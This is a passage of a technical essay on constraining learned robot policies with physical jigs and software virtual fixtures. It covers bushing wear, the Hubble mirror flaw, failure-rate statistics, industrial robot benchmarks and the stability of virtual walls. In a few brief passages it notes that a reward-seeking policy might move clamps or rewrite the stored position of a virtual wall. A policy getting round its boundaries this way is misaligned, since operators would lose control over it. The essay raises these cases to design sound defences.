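A jig that satisfies the fourth premise may stop satisfying it as it wears. In the drill plate example, the worst error is about 2.17 times the clearance, plus 0.02 mm for bending. The clearance can therefore grow from 0.02 mm to about 0.037 mm before a hole can be 0.1 mm off. A machinist can check the wear with a hardened pin 6.035 mm in diameter. If the pin slides into the bore, the bushing needs replacing.

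How soon that happens depends on the material. Carbide bushings last 10 to 50 times as long as steel ones, according to an estimate in Cutting Tool Engineering. Cutting Tool Engineering recommends steel for a run of 100,000 holes and carbide for a million or more.

The bushing's rate of wear also depends on how hard the robot hits it on the way in, which a policy update can change. The guarantee still holds after an update, because it applies only while the bushing is within tolerance, but an inspection schedule based on the old version's rate of wear might no longer be adequate.

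The drill can wear out as well. Muryani, Aripin and colleagues (2026), in *Sleeve material, height, and drill surface changes in guided endodontics*, ran dental drills through resin, metal and hard ceramic guide sleeves without continuous cooling. The sleeves kept their hardness after one use each, but more than half of the drills had severe damage to their cutting edges, which an inspection of the sleeves alone would have missed.

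Other jigs are wrong from the start. In November 2012 the medical device maker Stryker told surgeons to stop using its ShapeMatch guides, which were custom-made for each patient to help position the parts of an artificial knee. Stryker's *FDA Classifies Voluntary ShapeMatch® Cutting Guides Recall as Class I Recall* (2013) explains that some guides may not have matched the surgeon's plan, or may have fallen outside the range that the US regulator had cleared. Healio (2013) reported 41 malfunctions and three temporary injuries.

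Regulators elsewhere gave different accounts of the fault. Health Canada said the manufacturer may have made some guides from values that differed from those on its web portal. Australia's regulator, the TGA, said all the guides had the correct values but the portal may have shown the wrong ones. Either way, a surgeon who approved the values on the screen could have received a guide made to different ones. Both regulators also found that the instructions gave too little information about positioning the guide, and even a correctly made guide misdirects the drill if it is positioned wrongly.

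The best-known wrong template is probably the one for the Hubble Space Telescope. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) traces the telescope's blurred images to an optical device called a null corrector. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, repeatedly polished the main mirror and tested its shape against this device. A lens in the device was 1.3 mm out of place because an instrument that should have measured to the end of a spacing rod had focused on the rod's cap instead. As a result, Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror to the wrong shape, with an error ten times the tolerance.

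Investigators found the null corrector exactly as the workers had left it and could calculate the mirror's shape from it. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993 (NASA, *Hubble's Mirror Flaw*).

### Safety and liveness

Even when all four premises are true, the robot may never drill the panel. Computer scientists distinguish safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually does. "Safety" here covers more than protection from injury, so "no hole is in the wrong place" is a safety property.

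*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) makes the distinction precise. When a system violates a safety property, there is an identifiable point after which nothing it does can undo the violation, as when a robot drills a hole in the wrong place. Liveness properties have no such point, because however long the robot has moved around the bushing without drilling, it could still drill the hole next.

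They also proved that every property is a combination of one safety property and one liveness property. "The robot drills all forty holes correctly" splits into "it never drills a hole incorrectly" and "it eventually drills all forty". A jig can guarantee the first part, except for errors it doesn't block, such as drilling to the wrong depth. It cannot guarantee the second, because it only blocks motion and something else has to move the drill. An idle robot never drills a hole incorrectly but never does anything good either, a point the programming newsletter Computer Things makes about idle systems in general.

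Software has a similar limit. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) describe Schneider's result that a monitor that watches another program and halts it when it is about to break a rule can enforce only safety properties. A jig blocks some motions and lets the rest continue, but like the monitor, it can only remove options.

A jig also doesn't provide every safety property. Alpern and Schneider count freedom from deadlock as one, so a drill that wedges permanently in its bushing arguably violates a safety property. "The robot finishes each hole within a minute" is another, because a missed deadline can't be undone. A jig guarantees neither, and a very tight bushing makes both harder to achieve.

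### Checking the premises instead of the policy

A critic can accept the logic and still think the argument achieves little, because the conclusion follows from the premises almost by definition and every hard case above is one where a premise is false. The argument replaces the difficult question of whether the policy is safe with four others that may be just as difficult. False premises are also more dangerous when the policy is capable. A human driller leaves the clamps alone out of habit and common sense, but a policy that learns by trial and error may move them and find that doing so increases its reward.

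The reply is that the trade is worth making because people can inspect a jig. A machinist can measure all of a bushing's handful of dimensions, but nobody can check what a policy does on every possible input. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each colour, has 256^150,528 possible values, a number with more than 362,000 digits. Most of those images are noise that no camera would record, but nobody can list the ones that a camera would.

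Testing a sample of situations gives a weaker result. If a policy gets through N independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/N. Showing a rate below one in a million at that confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, under conditions that match actual use. The tester has to repeat the trials after the policy is retrained, but the measurements of the jig remain valid.

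*Fixtures in Manufacturing and Mobile Autonomy*, a blog post by vpeng2, applies the same reasoning to driverless vehicles on farms and in mines. A truck that stays on a graded haul road meets far fewer situations than one that can go anywhere, so its makers have less to validate. The post offers no test data, but it notes that roads erode and painted lines fade, so these boundaries need inspection too.

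This reply works much better for some premises than for others. An engineer can measure force, clearance and position, but no instrument can show that the controller has *no* other way to cause the harm. Somebody has to think of the clamp, the elbow and the second arm, and know where people will stand. Tölle and colleagues name a version of this problem as the key limitation of their method, which assumes that the engineers already know the constraints. A careful team can probably list the possibilities in a fenced cell with one arm and six clamps, but probably not in a kitchen.

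People don't always make the measurements they could. Perkin-Elmer never checked the null corrector's dimensions after assembling it. Two other optical tests clearly showed the error, but the staff discounted both because they thought those instruments were the faulty ones. NASA had accepted a plan that relied on the null corrector alone. The critic can fairly point out that a measurable premise stayed false for about nine years without anyone acting on it. But the two tests did detect the error, and when investigators measured the lens spacing in 1990, that one measurement explained the blur in detail, whereas an engineer who suspects a learned policy has no single dimension to measure.

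## Repeatability when the robot's motion varies

Even with a perfect jig, a learned policy may miss the bushing, jam the drill or leave the panel undrilled. A factory needs to know how often that happens and how much the finished parts differ from one another, and the repeatability figure in a robot's brochure doesn't measure either.

### How ISO 9283 measures repeatability

Robot makers get that figure from a test in ISO 9283, the international standard for measuring the performance of industrial robots. A tester commands one pose (a position and an orientation), sends the arm there 30 times and measures where it stops. The average of the measured positions is the centre of the cluster. If l̄ is the mean distance of the stops from that centre and S is the standard deviation of those distances, the position repeatability is

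RP = l̄ + 3S.

For example, an arm whose stops lie 0.02 mm from the centre on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mm, has a repeatability (RP) of 0.05 mm. If the errors follow the same bell curve in every direction, roughly one stop in 200 lies farther from the centre than RP.

The test repeats one fixed command, and a learned policy has none. Suppose the policy stops the arm in 30 places spread over 4 mm. Some of that spread may be error, and some may come from the policy correctly following a part that had moved. Measurements of the arm alone can't distinguish the two.

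The tester can instead apply the same formula to the hole positions in the finished parts, measured from the edges of each panel. But this leaves out panels with no hole. If a policy drills 960 panels and jams or stops early on another 40, the 960 holes may still be in nearly the same position. A jig makes missing holes more likely, because when a policy aims 3 mm off, the drill hits the face of the plate instead of making a misplaced hole. The tester therefore needs both the spread of the finished results and the failure rate.

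A single repeatability figure doesn't describe both the usual error and an occasional large miss well. Suppose 29 holes are in exactly the right place and one is 5 mm away. The formula gives a repeatability of about 2.9 mm, which far overstates the error in the 29 good holes and understates the error in the bad one.

### How many clean cycles show a low failure rate

The rule that N clean trials put the failure rate below about 3/N comes from a short calculation. If each cycle fails independently with probability p, the chance of n cycles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

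(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

To show that a policy fails less than once in 10,000 cycles, a tester needs about 30,000 cycles without a failure. At one cycle a minute, this takes 500 hours, or about three weeks of running day and night. One failure along the way raises the requirement to about 47,000 cycles, and two raise it to about 63,000. The cycles also have to match actual use, so 30,000 of them on one batch of panels under one set of lamps would be weak evidence of how the policy will perform on the next batch.

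A failure rate this low matters when a product needs many steps. A policy that failed on 4% of holes would leave a fault in about four out of five forty-hole panels. At one failure in 10,000 holes, about one panel in 250 would have a fault.

Google DeepMind's best-known factory result is still far from that rate. On 10 November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the company's newest vision-language-action model, which it had tested on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid robot, picked metal brackets from bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them in the matching containers. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that it succeeded 96% of the time. *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said performance dropped only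 slightly in the move to the real line.

凤凰网 notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. The fewer the attempts, the less certain the 96% figure is. If the robot succeeded 48 times out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be from 86% to 99.5%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range narrows to between 94.6% and 97.1%. If the true rate is 96%, the robot fails once in 25 attempts, which is 400 times as often as once in 10,000.

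That comparison is a little unfair to a proof of concept, because a robot can often retry a failed pick. If it noticed every failure and each attempt had the same independent chance of success, it would fail twice in a row only once in 625 picks. In practice, the cause of the first failure, such as a tangled bracket, may well spoil the second attempt too. Retrying also can't repair a misplaced hole. A jig prevents misplaced holes, which turns some permanent errors into failures that the robot can retry, provided it hasn't damaged anything.

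### Why a fixed boundary cannot be both tight and adaptable

Factories buy learned policies largely to handle parts that arrive in slightly different places, but a tight boundary may keep the robot from adjusting to those differences.

Suppose panels arrive up to 5 mm to the left or right of their nominal position. The correct place for each hole then shifts by the same amount relative to the floor. A boundary fixed to the floor must allow for all of these places, so it must leave 10 mm of room. If a panel sits 5 mm to the left and the policy drills 5 mm to the right of the hole's nominal position, the hole is off by 10 mm but still within the boundary.

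If the hole has to be within 0.05 mm of its place, this boundary is useless for accuracy. Tightening it doesn't help, because with 0.1 mm of room the drill could reach exactly the right place on only about one panel in a hundred, assuming the panels' positions are spread evenly across the 10 mm.

The same boundary may still protect a bystander. A stop that keeps the arm a metre from someone standing behind a line on the floor can allow another 10 mm of travel without endangering them. The risk of a collision depends on where the person is relative to the floor, while the accuracy of a hole depends on where the panel is. A boundary works best when it is attached to the object or surface from which the harm is measured.

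One way to remove the conflict is to push each panel against locators before drilling, as in the 3-2-1 rule. The panel then always sits in the same place, so a tight boundary on the floor works. But a factory that can do this cheaply has less need for a controller that adapts to the panel's position.

### Jigs that travel with the part

The other solution is to attach the jig to the part. Pins on the jig fit into existing holes in the panel, so the bushing moves with the panel. The 5 mm offset no longer affects the hole's position, but three smaller errors remain. If the pins seat the jig within 0.02 mm, the drill's play adds 0.02 mm at the panel's surface, and a limit on side force keeps bending below 0.01 mm, the hole is at most 0.05 mm out of place.

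The ADUbot's drill jig works this way. A learned policy could take over the search for the jig. It would have to follow the panel's 5 mm of movement well enough to bring the drill within about 1 mm of the bushing, where the rounded entrance can catch it. The policy's positioning could then be twenty times less accurate than the hole's has to be.

This precision depends on how the jig seats on each part. A metal chip 0.05 mm thick under one contact could use up the whole allowance. Someone also has to move the jig from part to part or make enough copies for all the parts in progress. A cell with people nearby still needs a boundary fixed to the floor.

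A robot can also use a camera to set its motion relative to the part. *Knowledge-Guided Hierarchical Policy Learning for High-Precision Cylindrical Assembly under Tight Tolerances* (Lian, Liu and Sun, 2026) describes a policy trained to fit a shaft 169.90 mm across into a 170.00 mm hole and line up eight small connecting holes around it. Each part has its own fixture with coded markers. The camera locates the markers, and a fixed conversion turns their position into the part's position. This assumes that the part never moves within its fixture.

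The camera's stated accuracy is 12 micrometres plus 12 for every metre of distance. At 2 metres the error is about 0.036 mm, well within the 0.1 mm gap. At 10 metres, the limit of the camera's range, it is about 0.132 mm, which is more than the gap. The markers provide accuracy but don't block any motion, so nothing physically confines the shaft until it enters the hole.

### Whether a policy can reach the jig

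A conventional robot in a calibrated cell can easily arrive within a millimetre of a bushing, but today's general-purpose policies may not manage it. *LIBERO-Industry* (Sung, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compares typical precision across types of control. Conventional programs usually repeat to within less than a millimetre. Policies trained by imitation for one structured task have matched that in some settings, while general-purpose policies have missed by centimetres in some placement tests.

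A bushing with 1 mm of rounding won't catch a drill that arrives a centimetre away. The factory would need to put a much wider funnel around each hole, train a policy for this one job, or have a second controller take over near the jig and search for the hole by touch.

*LIBERO-Industry* is a set of 216 simulated tasks that add factory conditions to LIBERO, a benchmark on which leading policies score above 90%. A robot moves objects from a conveyor into a stationary slot, from a plate into a moving slot, or from one moving line to another. The fixtures are loose by factory standards, because each slot is about a centimetre larger than the object.

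Five policies trained on the original LIBERO, but not on the new tasks, each made 360 attempts and failed every time. The same arithmetic as before, with success and failure swapped, puts each policy's success rate on tasks like these below about 0.8%.

To see where performance broke down, Sung and colleagues added the difficulties in stages for π0.5, a successor to π0. It succeeded 97.0% of the time in the original setting and 43.8% once the scene included factory trays, a conveyor and time limits. Success fell to 2.1% when the task grew from one object to several, and to zero after the final change. In those last two stages, the arm failed to reach an object in 132 and 202 of the 240 attempts, so better slots would have prevented few of these failures. Each stage could change more than one thing, so the results don't isolate the effect of the conveyor or any other single factor.

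Training on similar tasks helped in a physical test where an arm moved toys from a conveyor to a tray. Two versions of π0.5 were trained on the same 95 demonstrations on the real arm. The version also trained on simulated factory tasks placed 25 of 72 toys at the slower belt speed and 17 of 72 at the faster one, while the version also trained on ordinary LIBERO tasks placed 19 and 3. Even the better version failed to place about two-thirds of the toys at the slower speed, although a broad tray requires much less precision than a bushing.

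Factories also need more from a controller than a high success rate. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, checked 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria, including safety, fast response and the cost of fitting the model into a production system. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria and usually did well in just a few areas. The researchers made these judgements with help from a language model and validated them against experts' judgements.

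### Fixtures on a Siemens packing line

An experiment in a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, shows what fixtures can contribute when the policy has trained on the actual job. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, May 2026) describes two robot arms packing small accessories. One arm had to pick a transparent bag containing a manual and a cable from a pile and put it into the gap beside a product in a cardboard box. The bag and its contents had to stay below the level at which the box closes. The other arm pushed stray contents into the gap and pressed the bag flat.

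The team trained π0.5 further on 2,535 recorded episodes from the factory, about ten hours of data. It also added fixtures to keep the box and bin in place and light panels to keep the lighting steady. Training started with easy arrangements of a few bags whose contents had settled to one side, then moved on to dense, scrambled piles. The policy had to reach 70% success in each round before the next began. The episodes included 242 that showed the policy how to recover from mistakes, such as picking up several bags at once.

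In the final tests, the policy worked through piles of 30 bags with one minute for each. The team recorded the errors in the two trials that used fully scrambled bags:

| What went wrong | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents remained on top of the product | 65% |
| The arm picked up several bags | 23% |
| The bag did not go fully into the box | 15% |
| The arm grasped the bag badly or missed it | 15% |

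The shares add up to more than 100% because some attempts had more than one error. Zhu and colleagues say that the success rates did not meet expectations but don't give an overall rate. Their percentages for the separate trials fit 13 failures in each, which would mean that the policy packed about 57% of the bags. (Twenty-six failures in each would also fit, but a policy that had passed the 70% requirement probably didn't do that badly.)

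The fixtures kept the box and the bin in the same positions, but the arrangement of the pile still varied, and the contents of each bag slid around as the arm moved it. In some attempts, the hook on the cable's plug caught on the manual, and the arm couldn't push it into the gap. The transparent edges of the bags were also hard to distinguish, so the arm sometimes lifted several bags at once.

The bags that didn't go fully into the box are a more surprising failure, since the fixture held the box still. A conventional program could have used the known position of the gap, but the policy had to locate it from images, and its wrist camera had a badly blocked view from an extreme angle. Holding parts in a fixed place helps a policy that depends on cameras only if the cameras have a clear view of those parts.

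Other fixtures might have helped more. A dispenser that released one bag at a time would make it much harder to pick up several, and a funnel over the gap could guide in a bag that was slightly out of position. A bar across the top of the box, at the height where it closes, would at least detect contents that stuck out. The dispenser and the funnel would have to suit this bag and this box, so the factory might need new ones when the product changed.

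### Soft jigs

A soft jig is meant to avoid the need for a new device for every part. The jig in *Soft-Jig-Driven Assembly Operations* (Kiyokawa, Sakuma and colleagues, 2020) is a stretchy silicone bag filled with glass beads. A robot presses a part into the bag, which moulds to the part's shape. A pump then removes the air, which locks the beads together and stiffens the bag around the part. Letting the air back in resets the bag.

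The jig held a motor and a metal plate upright in every position the researchers tried, including one where pins on the bottom of the motor would have kept it from standing on a flat surface. It resisted sideways pushes less reliably, failing all five attempts in four combinations of part, position and direction. Silicone also deforms more easily than steel, so the part can settle in a slightly different place each time, and the robot has to measure the part's position.

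A later version, described in *Soft Regrasping Tool Inspired by Jamming Gripper* (Kiyokawa, Hu and colleagues, 2025), makes a more regular shape. The robot stamps a three-sided pyramid into the bag, stiffens the bag and drops a part into the hollow. The part should slide to the bottom and come to rest in a predictable position, so the robot can pick it up again with a better grip. The stamped hollow differed from the intended shape by up to 4.4 mm.

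The researchers dropped ten kinds of part 20 times each and counted a drop as successful if the part landed within 5 mm and 5° of its target. The success rate was above 80% for most parts, but only 65 to 80% for four of them. Some parts bounced off the elastic silicone. Others stuck on the way down because the surface's high friction, which helps hold a part, also makes it harder for the part to slide into place.

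A tolerance of 5 mm is 100 times the 0.05 mm in the drilling example, so these jigs can't replace a bushing. They could help a robot that needs a part roughly upright before a more precise step. The suction supports that Pan, Kiyokawa and Harada arranged for disassembly fill a similar role, because a program can choose and place them again for a different product.

Soft jigs are also harder to inspect. They take a new shape every time they stiffen, so any guarantee about the part's position needs a new measurement each time. Modular fixtures, built from standard blocks, pins and clamps, are a better compromise where precision matters. They need inspection after each rebuild but then stay the same for the whole batch.

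### When custom jigs cost too much

A jig that costs €2,000 adds two cents to the cost of each part in a run of 100,000. In a run of 50, it adds €40. The factory also has to design the jig, wait for it, store it and check it. For products that change every few weeks, the expense, work and delay can outweigh the benefit of a more certain result. Kube and colleagues describe a similar change in robots, as factories buy more arms that they can quickly move from one job to another. In their view, these arms already have good mechanical repeatability, but a lack of adaptable control limits their usefulness.

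The 2018 World Robot Summit, a competition in Tokyo, was an early test of working without jigs. *Team O2AS at the World Robot Summit 2018* (von Drigalski, Nakashima and colleagues, 2020) describes three robot arms that assembled a belt drive with general-purpose grippers. The team argued that custom jigs only make sense on lines that produce many thousands of identical pieces. The organisers tested flexibility by revealing a second version of the belt drive about 30 hours before the teams had to build it.

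The team handled the change by defining every movement relative to the parts. An instruction might refer to the centre of a hole, and when the team entered the new part's dimensions, the software moved the target to match. This works like a jig that travels with the part, except that nothing physical holds the tool on target. The robots completed only some of the steps on the new version, and the team checked the rest in simulation.

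Errors of 1 to 2 mm remained, enough to leave parts slightly misaligned in the grippers. The team tried to push a peg into a bearing by feel, using a spiral search, but the peg often got stuck or the robot pressed hard enough to trigger its protective stop. A person had to unlock the robot after each stop, so the team left these force-based insertions out of the competition. The team finished fourth and won an award for its lean design.

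These robots didn't use a modern learned policy, which might handle the peg better. But even this system, which its designers describe as using no jigs, relied on simple fixtures. The team placed each part against the corner of a tray compartment to give it a known position, and a magnetic holder kept the screwdrivers in place between uses.

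## Virtual fixtures that guide or block motion by software

A factory that can't afford a new jig for every product could use a virtual fixture instead. This is a surface that exists only in the control program, which uses the robot's motors or brakes to guide or block motion. An engineer can reshape it for the next product by changing a few numbers. But it relies on the machinery that moves the robot, so it has more ways to fail than a steel plate.

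### Rosenberg's experiment

The idea of virtual fixtures comes from remote manipulation, in which a person steers a distant robot. Rosenberg (1992), in *The Use of Virtual Fixtures as Perceptual Overlays to Enhance Operator Performance*, compares them to a ruler, which helps a person draw a straighter line faster and with less attention, and protects the work if the pencil or knife slips. Rosenberg proposed giving the operator similar help through computed surfaces and sounds. Because the surfaces don't exist at the work site, they can pass through solid objects. In one example, a surgeon's scalpel follows a groove in an imaginary sheet of glass that runs through the patient's body and stops the blade from cutting too deep.

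To test this, Rosenberg had eight people wear an exoskeleton, a frame that tracked their arm movements and passed them to a robot arm across the laboratory. Watching through a camera, they moved a peg from one hole to another as fast as they could, with and without fixtures. The difficulty of a move, in bits, is

ID = log₂(2A / W),

where A is the distance and W is the difference between the hole's diameter and the peg's. Moving a 1.5 cm peg 16 cm to a 2 cm hole gives log₂(32 / 0.5) = 6 bits. Dividing the difficulty by the time taken gives a score in bits per second.

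The best of the eight fixtures funnelled the hand towards the hole and played a tone that changed as the peg got close. For the six people who tried it, the average score rose by 70%, from 2.76 to 4.69 bits per second. The average time fell from 1.54 to 0.92 seconds, or by about 41%. (Rosenberg gives 52%, having divided the difference by the average of the two times.)

Rosenberg used real walls in this experiment because he didn't want the limits of force-feedback hardware to affect the results. The exoskeleton pressed against acrylic sheets, and only the sounds came from a computer. The experiment is good evidence that guiding surfaces help people, but it doesn't show that software can produce a solid surface.

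One of the simpler fixtures, a flat surface that kept the hand level, cut the average time from 1.62 to 1.34 seconds, even though the robot's software already held the peg at the right height whatever the hand did. Rosenberg concluded that people had been wasting attention on a direction that didn't matter. A learned policy might not benefit in the same way. The software restriction on the robot, which Rosenberg had added only to simplify the task, is more relevant to bounding a policy.

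A follow-up study, *The Use of Virtual Fixtures to Enhance Operator Performance* (Rosenberg, 1993), added a delay between the operator and the robot. Without fixtures, a 250-millisecond delay reduced performance by 36% and a 450-millisecond delay by 44%. With the most effective fixtures, there was no measurable loss. The fixtures' surfaces were at the operator's end, so the delay didn't affect them, but they also wouldn't have moved if the distant task board had.

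### Guiding and blocking

The survey *Active Constraints/Virtual Fixtures* (Bowyer, Davies and Rodriguez y Baena, 2014) describes virtual fixtures as control algorithms that help a person and a robot work together by regulating motion differently in different directions. *Haptic Virtual Fixtures for Robot-Assisted Manipulation* (Abbott, Marayong and Okamura, 2007) describes the two main types. Guidance fixtures help keep a tool on a desired path or surface, while forbidden-region fixtures keep it out of part of the workspace and have no effect elsewhere.

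One way to build a guidance fixture is to have the robot measure the operator's push and split it into a part along the path, f∥, and a part across it, f⊥. The robot then moves at a velocity of

v = k (f∥ + c f⊥),

where k sets the overall speed and c sets how freely the tool can leave the path. If c is 1, there is no guidance. If c is 0, the robot ignores every sideways push.

Abbott and colleagues tested several levels of guidance on people tracing a curve, and found that guidance made them more accurate. But when people had to leave the curve to reach a target or go around an obstacle, stronger guidance made them slower and slightly less accurate. Designers therefore often leave c above 0 so that a person can override a misplaced fixture. This is sensible when the person's path is likely to be better than the fixture's, but a persistent push will then get the tool off the path, so the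 fixture isn't a boundary.

The same calculation works if the push comes from a learned policy instead of a hand. The program can remove the sideways part of each command, which is a simple example of the filters that rewrite a policy's actions.

### How far a tool sinks into a virtual wall

The usual forbidden-region fixture acts like a spring. It produces no force until the tool has crossed its surface, and then pushes back with

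F = K x,

where x is the depth of penetration and K is the stiffness. A push of 20 newtons sinks 10 mm into a virtual wall with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. The same push moves a solid steel guide of 10,000,000 newtons per metre by 0.002 mm. (The drill in the earlier example bent more because a drill is much thinner than the guide.) A depth of 10 mm may be acceptable for keeping an arm away from a bystander, but it is useless for placing a hole within 0.1 mm.

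The motors also limit the wall's force. If they can produce at most 50 newtons, this wall reaches its full strength at a depth of 25 mm, and anything that keeps pushing with more than 50 newtons goes through.

Many industrial arms have gears that make them hard to push out of position. Their software can create a wall by never commanding a movement into the forbidden region, and Abbott and colleagues note that such a wall can be infinitely stiff. A policy that only sends requests to this software cannot get through the wall by requesting more force.

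The arm still has momentum. Suppose it approaches the wall at 0.5 metres per second, the software takes 10 milliseconds to react, and the brakes then slow the arm at 5 metres per second squared. The arm travels 5 mm before it begins to slow down and another 25 mm before it stops, so the software has to begin to react at least 30 mm before the wall. Flexible joints can let the tool travel further. Abbott and colleagues put a spring between a tool and the stage that moved it, and found that they could prevent the tool from penetrating the wall by shifting the wall to allow for the robot's momentum and the mechanics of the user's hand.

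### Why sampling and delay limit stiffness

Engineers can't simply set K to the stiffness of steel, because the control program reads the tool's position only every T seconds and holds the force constant in between. The force therefore lags behind that of a real spring, so it is slightly too weak as the tool moves into the wall and slightly too strong as it moves out. As a result, the wall returns more energy than it absorbed, and the tool can start to bounce in and out.

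Weir and Colgate, in *Stability of Haptic Displays*, give a short derivation of the limit. In one interval, a tool moving at speed v travels a distance vT, and the error in the force adds up to ½K(vT)² of energy. Damping in the mechanism, b, removes bv²T over the same interval. The damping has to remove at least as much energy as the error adds:

½Kv²T² ≤ bv²T, so K ≤ 2b/T.

Suppose the device resists motion with 1 newton at a speed of one metre per second, so b is 1. At 1,000 updates per second, the wall's stiffness can safely reach 2,000 newtons per metre, the value in the example. At 100 updates per second, the limit drops to 200, and a 20-newton push sinks 10 cm into the wall. If the wall's force changed only as often as GR00T N1 produces a new plan, about 15 times a second, the limit would be 30 and the same push would sink 67 cm. The wall therefore needs its own fast control loop, separate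 from the policy.

More damping permits a stiffer wall, but to match the steel guide at 1,000 updates per second, the device would need so much damping that moving it at 10 cm per second would take 500 newtons. Coarse position sensors also limit stiffness, although in one experiment that Weir and Colgate describe, the limit from sampling was almost a hundred times lower.

Delay makes the problem worse. Roberts, Moore and Colgate, in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, show that for a simple spring wall with a delay of n samples, it is enough to have

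b > (2n + 1) KT/2.

With the same device at 1,000 updates per second, a five-millisecond delay reduces the maximum stiffness this formula allows from 2,000 to about 180 newtons per metre. The formula is conservative, so a somewhat stiffer wall may be stable.

### What passivity adds

These limits come from a property called passivity. A device is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. For a device that starts with no stored energy, this means that

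∫₀ᵗ f(τ) v(τ) dτ ≥ 0 for all t ≥ 0,

where f is the force on the device and v is its velocity. Springs, weights and dampers are all passive. Connecting two passive systems always gives a stable result, so an engineer who has shown that the virtual wall is passive doesn't need a model of the person pushing on it. The person only has to be passive too, which is usually a reasonable assumption for fast vibrations.

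This resembles the argument for a bushing, because it covers a whole class of operators. However, a learned policy that commands powered motors can keep adding energy, so it may fall outside that class. Roberts and colleagues extend the result to operators that fall short of passivity by an amount η, provided the device has additional damping of η. Using this result requires knowing the largest η that the policy could produce. The policy's training doesn't provide that number, so it has to come from a limit outside the policy, as with the force on a bushing.

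A stable virtual wall can be too soft to protect anything. A foam cushion is passive, but a drill goes through it. Passivity prevents the wall from shaking or throwing the tool back, while its stiffness and force limit determine how far the tool can get.

Requiring passivity from every part of the system can be overcautious. Abbott and colleagues had people try to make a virtual wall unstable, and found that a model of the worst-case human user allowed considerably stiffer walls than passivity did. That model relies on the mechanics of human hands, so it wouldn't cover a policy driving a motor.

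A program can also track the energy flowing in and out of the wall, and add damping only when the wall has returned too much. *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments* reports stable contact with a wall of 120,000 newtons per metre using this method. A 20-newton push would sink about 0.17 mm into that wall, down from 10 mm, though the steel guide is still more than 80 times stiffer.

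### Cobots and surgical robots

In some machines, software sets the boundary but a mechanism resists the push. Edward Colgate and Michael Peshkin's cobots are the best-known example, though manufacturers now use the word for almost any robot that works near people. In the simplest version, the tool rides on a wheel that a small motor can steer but not drive, so the worker supplies all the forward motion. In open space, the computer turns the wheel to follow the worker's push. At a virtual wall, it turns the wheel parallel to the wall, so the tool can only roll along it.

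The steering motor doesn't have to match the worker's push, because the wheel's grip on the floor resists sideways motion. Abbott and colleagues describe fixtures on cobots as passive because they can restrict motion but not generate it. The boundary still fails if the wheel skids or the computer steers it the wrong way. A learned policy could take the worker's place by driving a separate motor, without access to the steering. The force limit would then depend on how hard the wheel can be pushed before it skids.

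Surgical robots often rely more on their motors to guide or block motion. In some robot-assisted knee replacements, the surgeon moves a saw or burr by hand, and the arm resists when the cutter reaches the edge of the bone that the plan says to remove. The Steady-Hand Robot at Johns Hopkins University, built for microsurgery, holds the tool together with the surgeon and moves slowly in proportion to the surgeon's push, so it can block a direction by not moving that way. Abbott and colleagues also describe a method that uses a 3-D model of the anatomy to guide the tip of a tool along a path while keeping its shaft out of forbidden regions. This is an advantage of software over a drill bushing, which doesn't constrain the parts of a robot behind the tool.

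If the patient's tissue moves during the operation, the boundary has to move with it. Bowyer and Rodriguez y Baena, in *Dynamic frictional constraints in translation and rotation*, warn that a moving boundary can push the surgeon's tool, which may reduce the surgeon's control and endanger the patient. A steel jig clamped to a bench cannot push the tool because it does not move.

### What has to keep working

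A jig needs the right shape, a firm mounting and enough strength. A virtual fixture depends on a longer chain of parts:

| What has to work | What can happen if it fails |
|---|---|
| Position sensors | The robot stops at the wrong place, or doesn't stop |
| Registration, which matches the plan to the real part | The wall is correct in the plan but misplaced on the part |
| Processor and control program | The wall reacts late or disappears |
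| Motors and gears | The tool pushes through the wall |
| Power supply | The wall disappears, unless brakes hold the arm |

A physical jig can sit badly on its pins, just as a virtual wall can be badly registered. But a person can often feel or see a loose jig, whereas a misplaced virtual wall may look perfect on the screen. Even if the plan is only half a degree out of line with the part, a wall 200 mm from the reference point is off by about 1.7 mm. Abbott and colleagues add that changing light or an object blocking the camera can make a wall that depends on vision less accurate.

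An engineer can allow for these errors by moving the wall away from the forbidden region. If registration could be off by 1.7 mm, the arm could bend by 0.3 mm and the tool could sink 0.2 mm into the wall, a wall 2.2 mm in front of the region still protects it. This margin can keep a cutter away from a nerve, but it doesn't help put a hole in the right place, because it shrinks the permitted region without making that region's position more certain.

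A steel plate also stays in place during a power cut. Many robots have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails, which stops the arm but may leave a drill halfway through a hole.

Rosenberg saw it as an advantage that a surgeon could remove a virtual fixture "at the touch of another button". When the fixture is a boundary on a learned policy, the policy must not be able to operate that button, just as it must not be able to loosen the clamps on a physical jig. If the policy's program can write to the file that stores a virtual wall's position, the policy can move the wall. Putting the wall on a separate controller that accepts only motion commands prevents this.

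### Fixtures learned from demonstrations or built from camera data

Engineers can define a virtual fixture by hand as a set of planes, cylinders or cones. Other systems derive the fixture from data, and some of these use learning, so a virtual fixture isn't always a non-learned boundary.

A boundary can use camera data without being learned. *Forbidden region virtual fixtures from streaming point clouds* (2014) describes forbidden regions built from live sets of measured 3-D points and tested on a surgical robot. A fixed, non-learned rule can turn such points into a wall, but the wall is only as good as the latest measurements.

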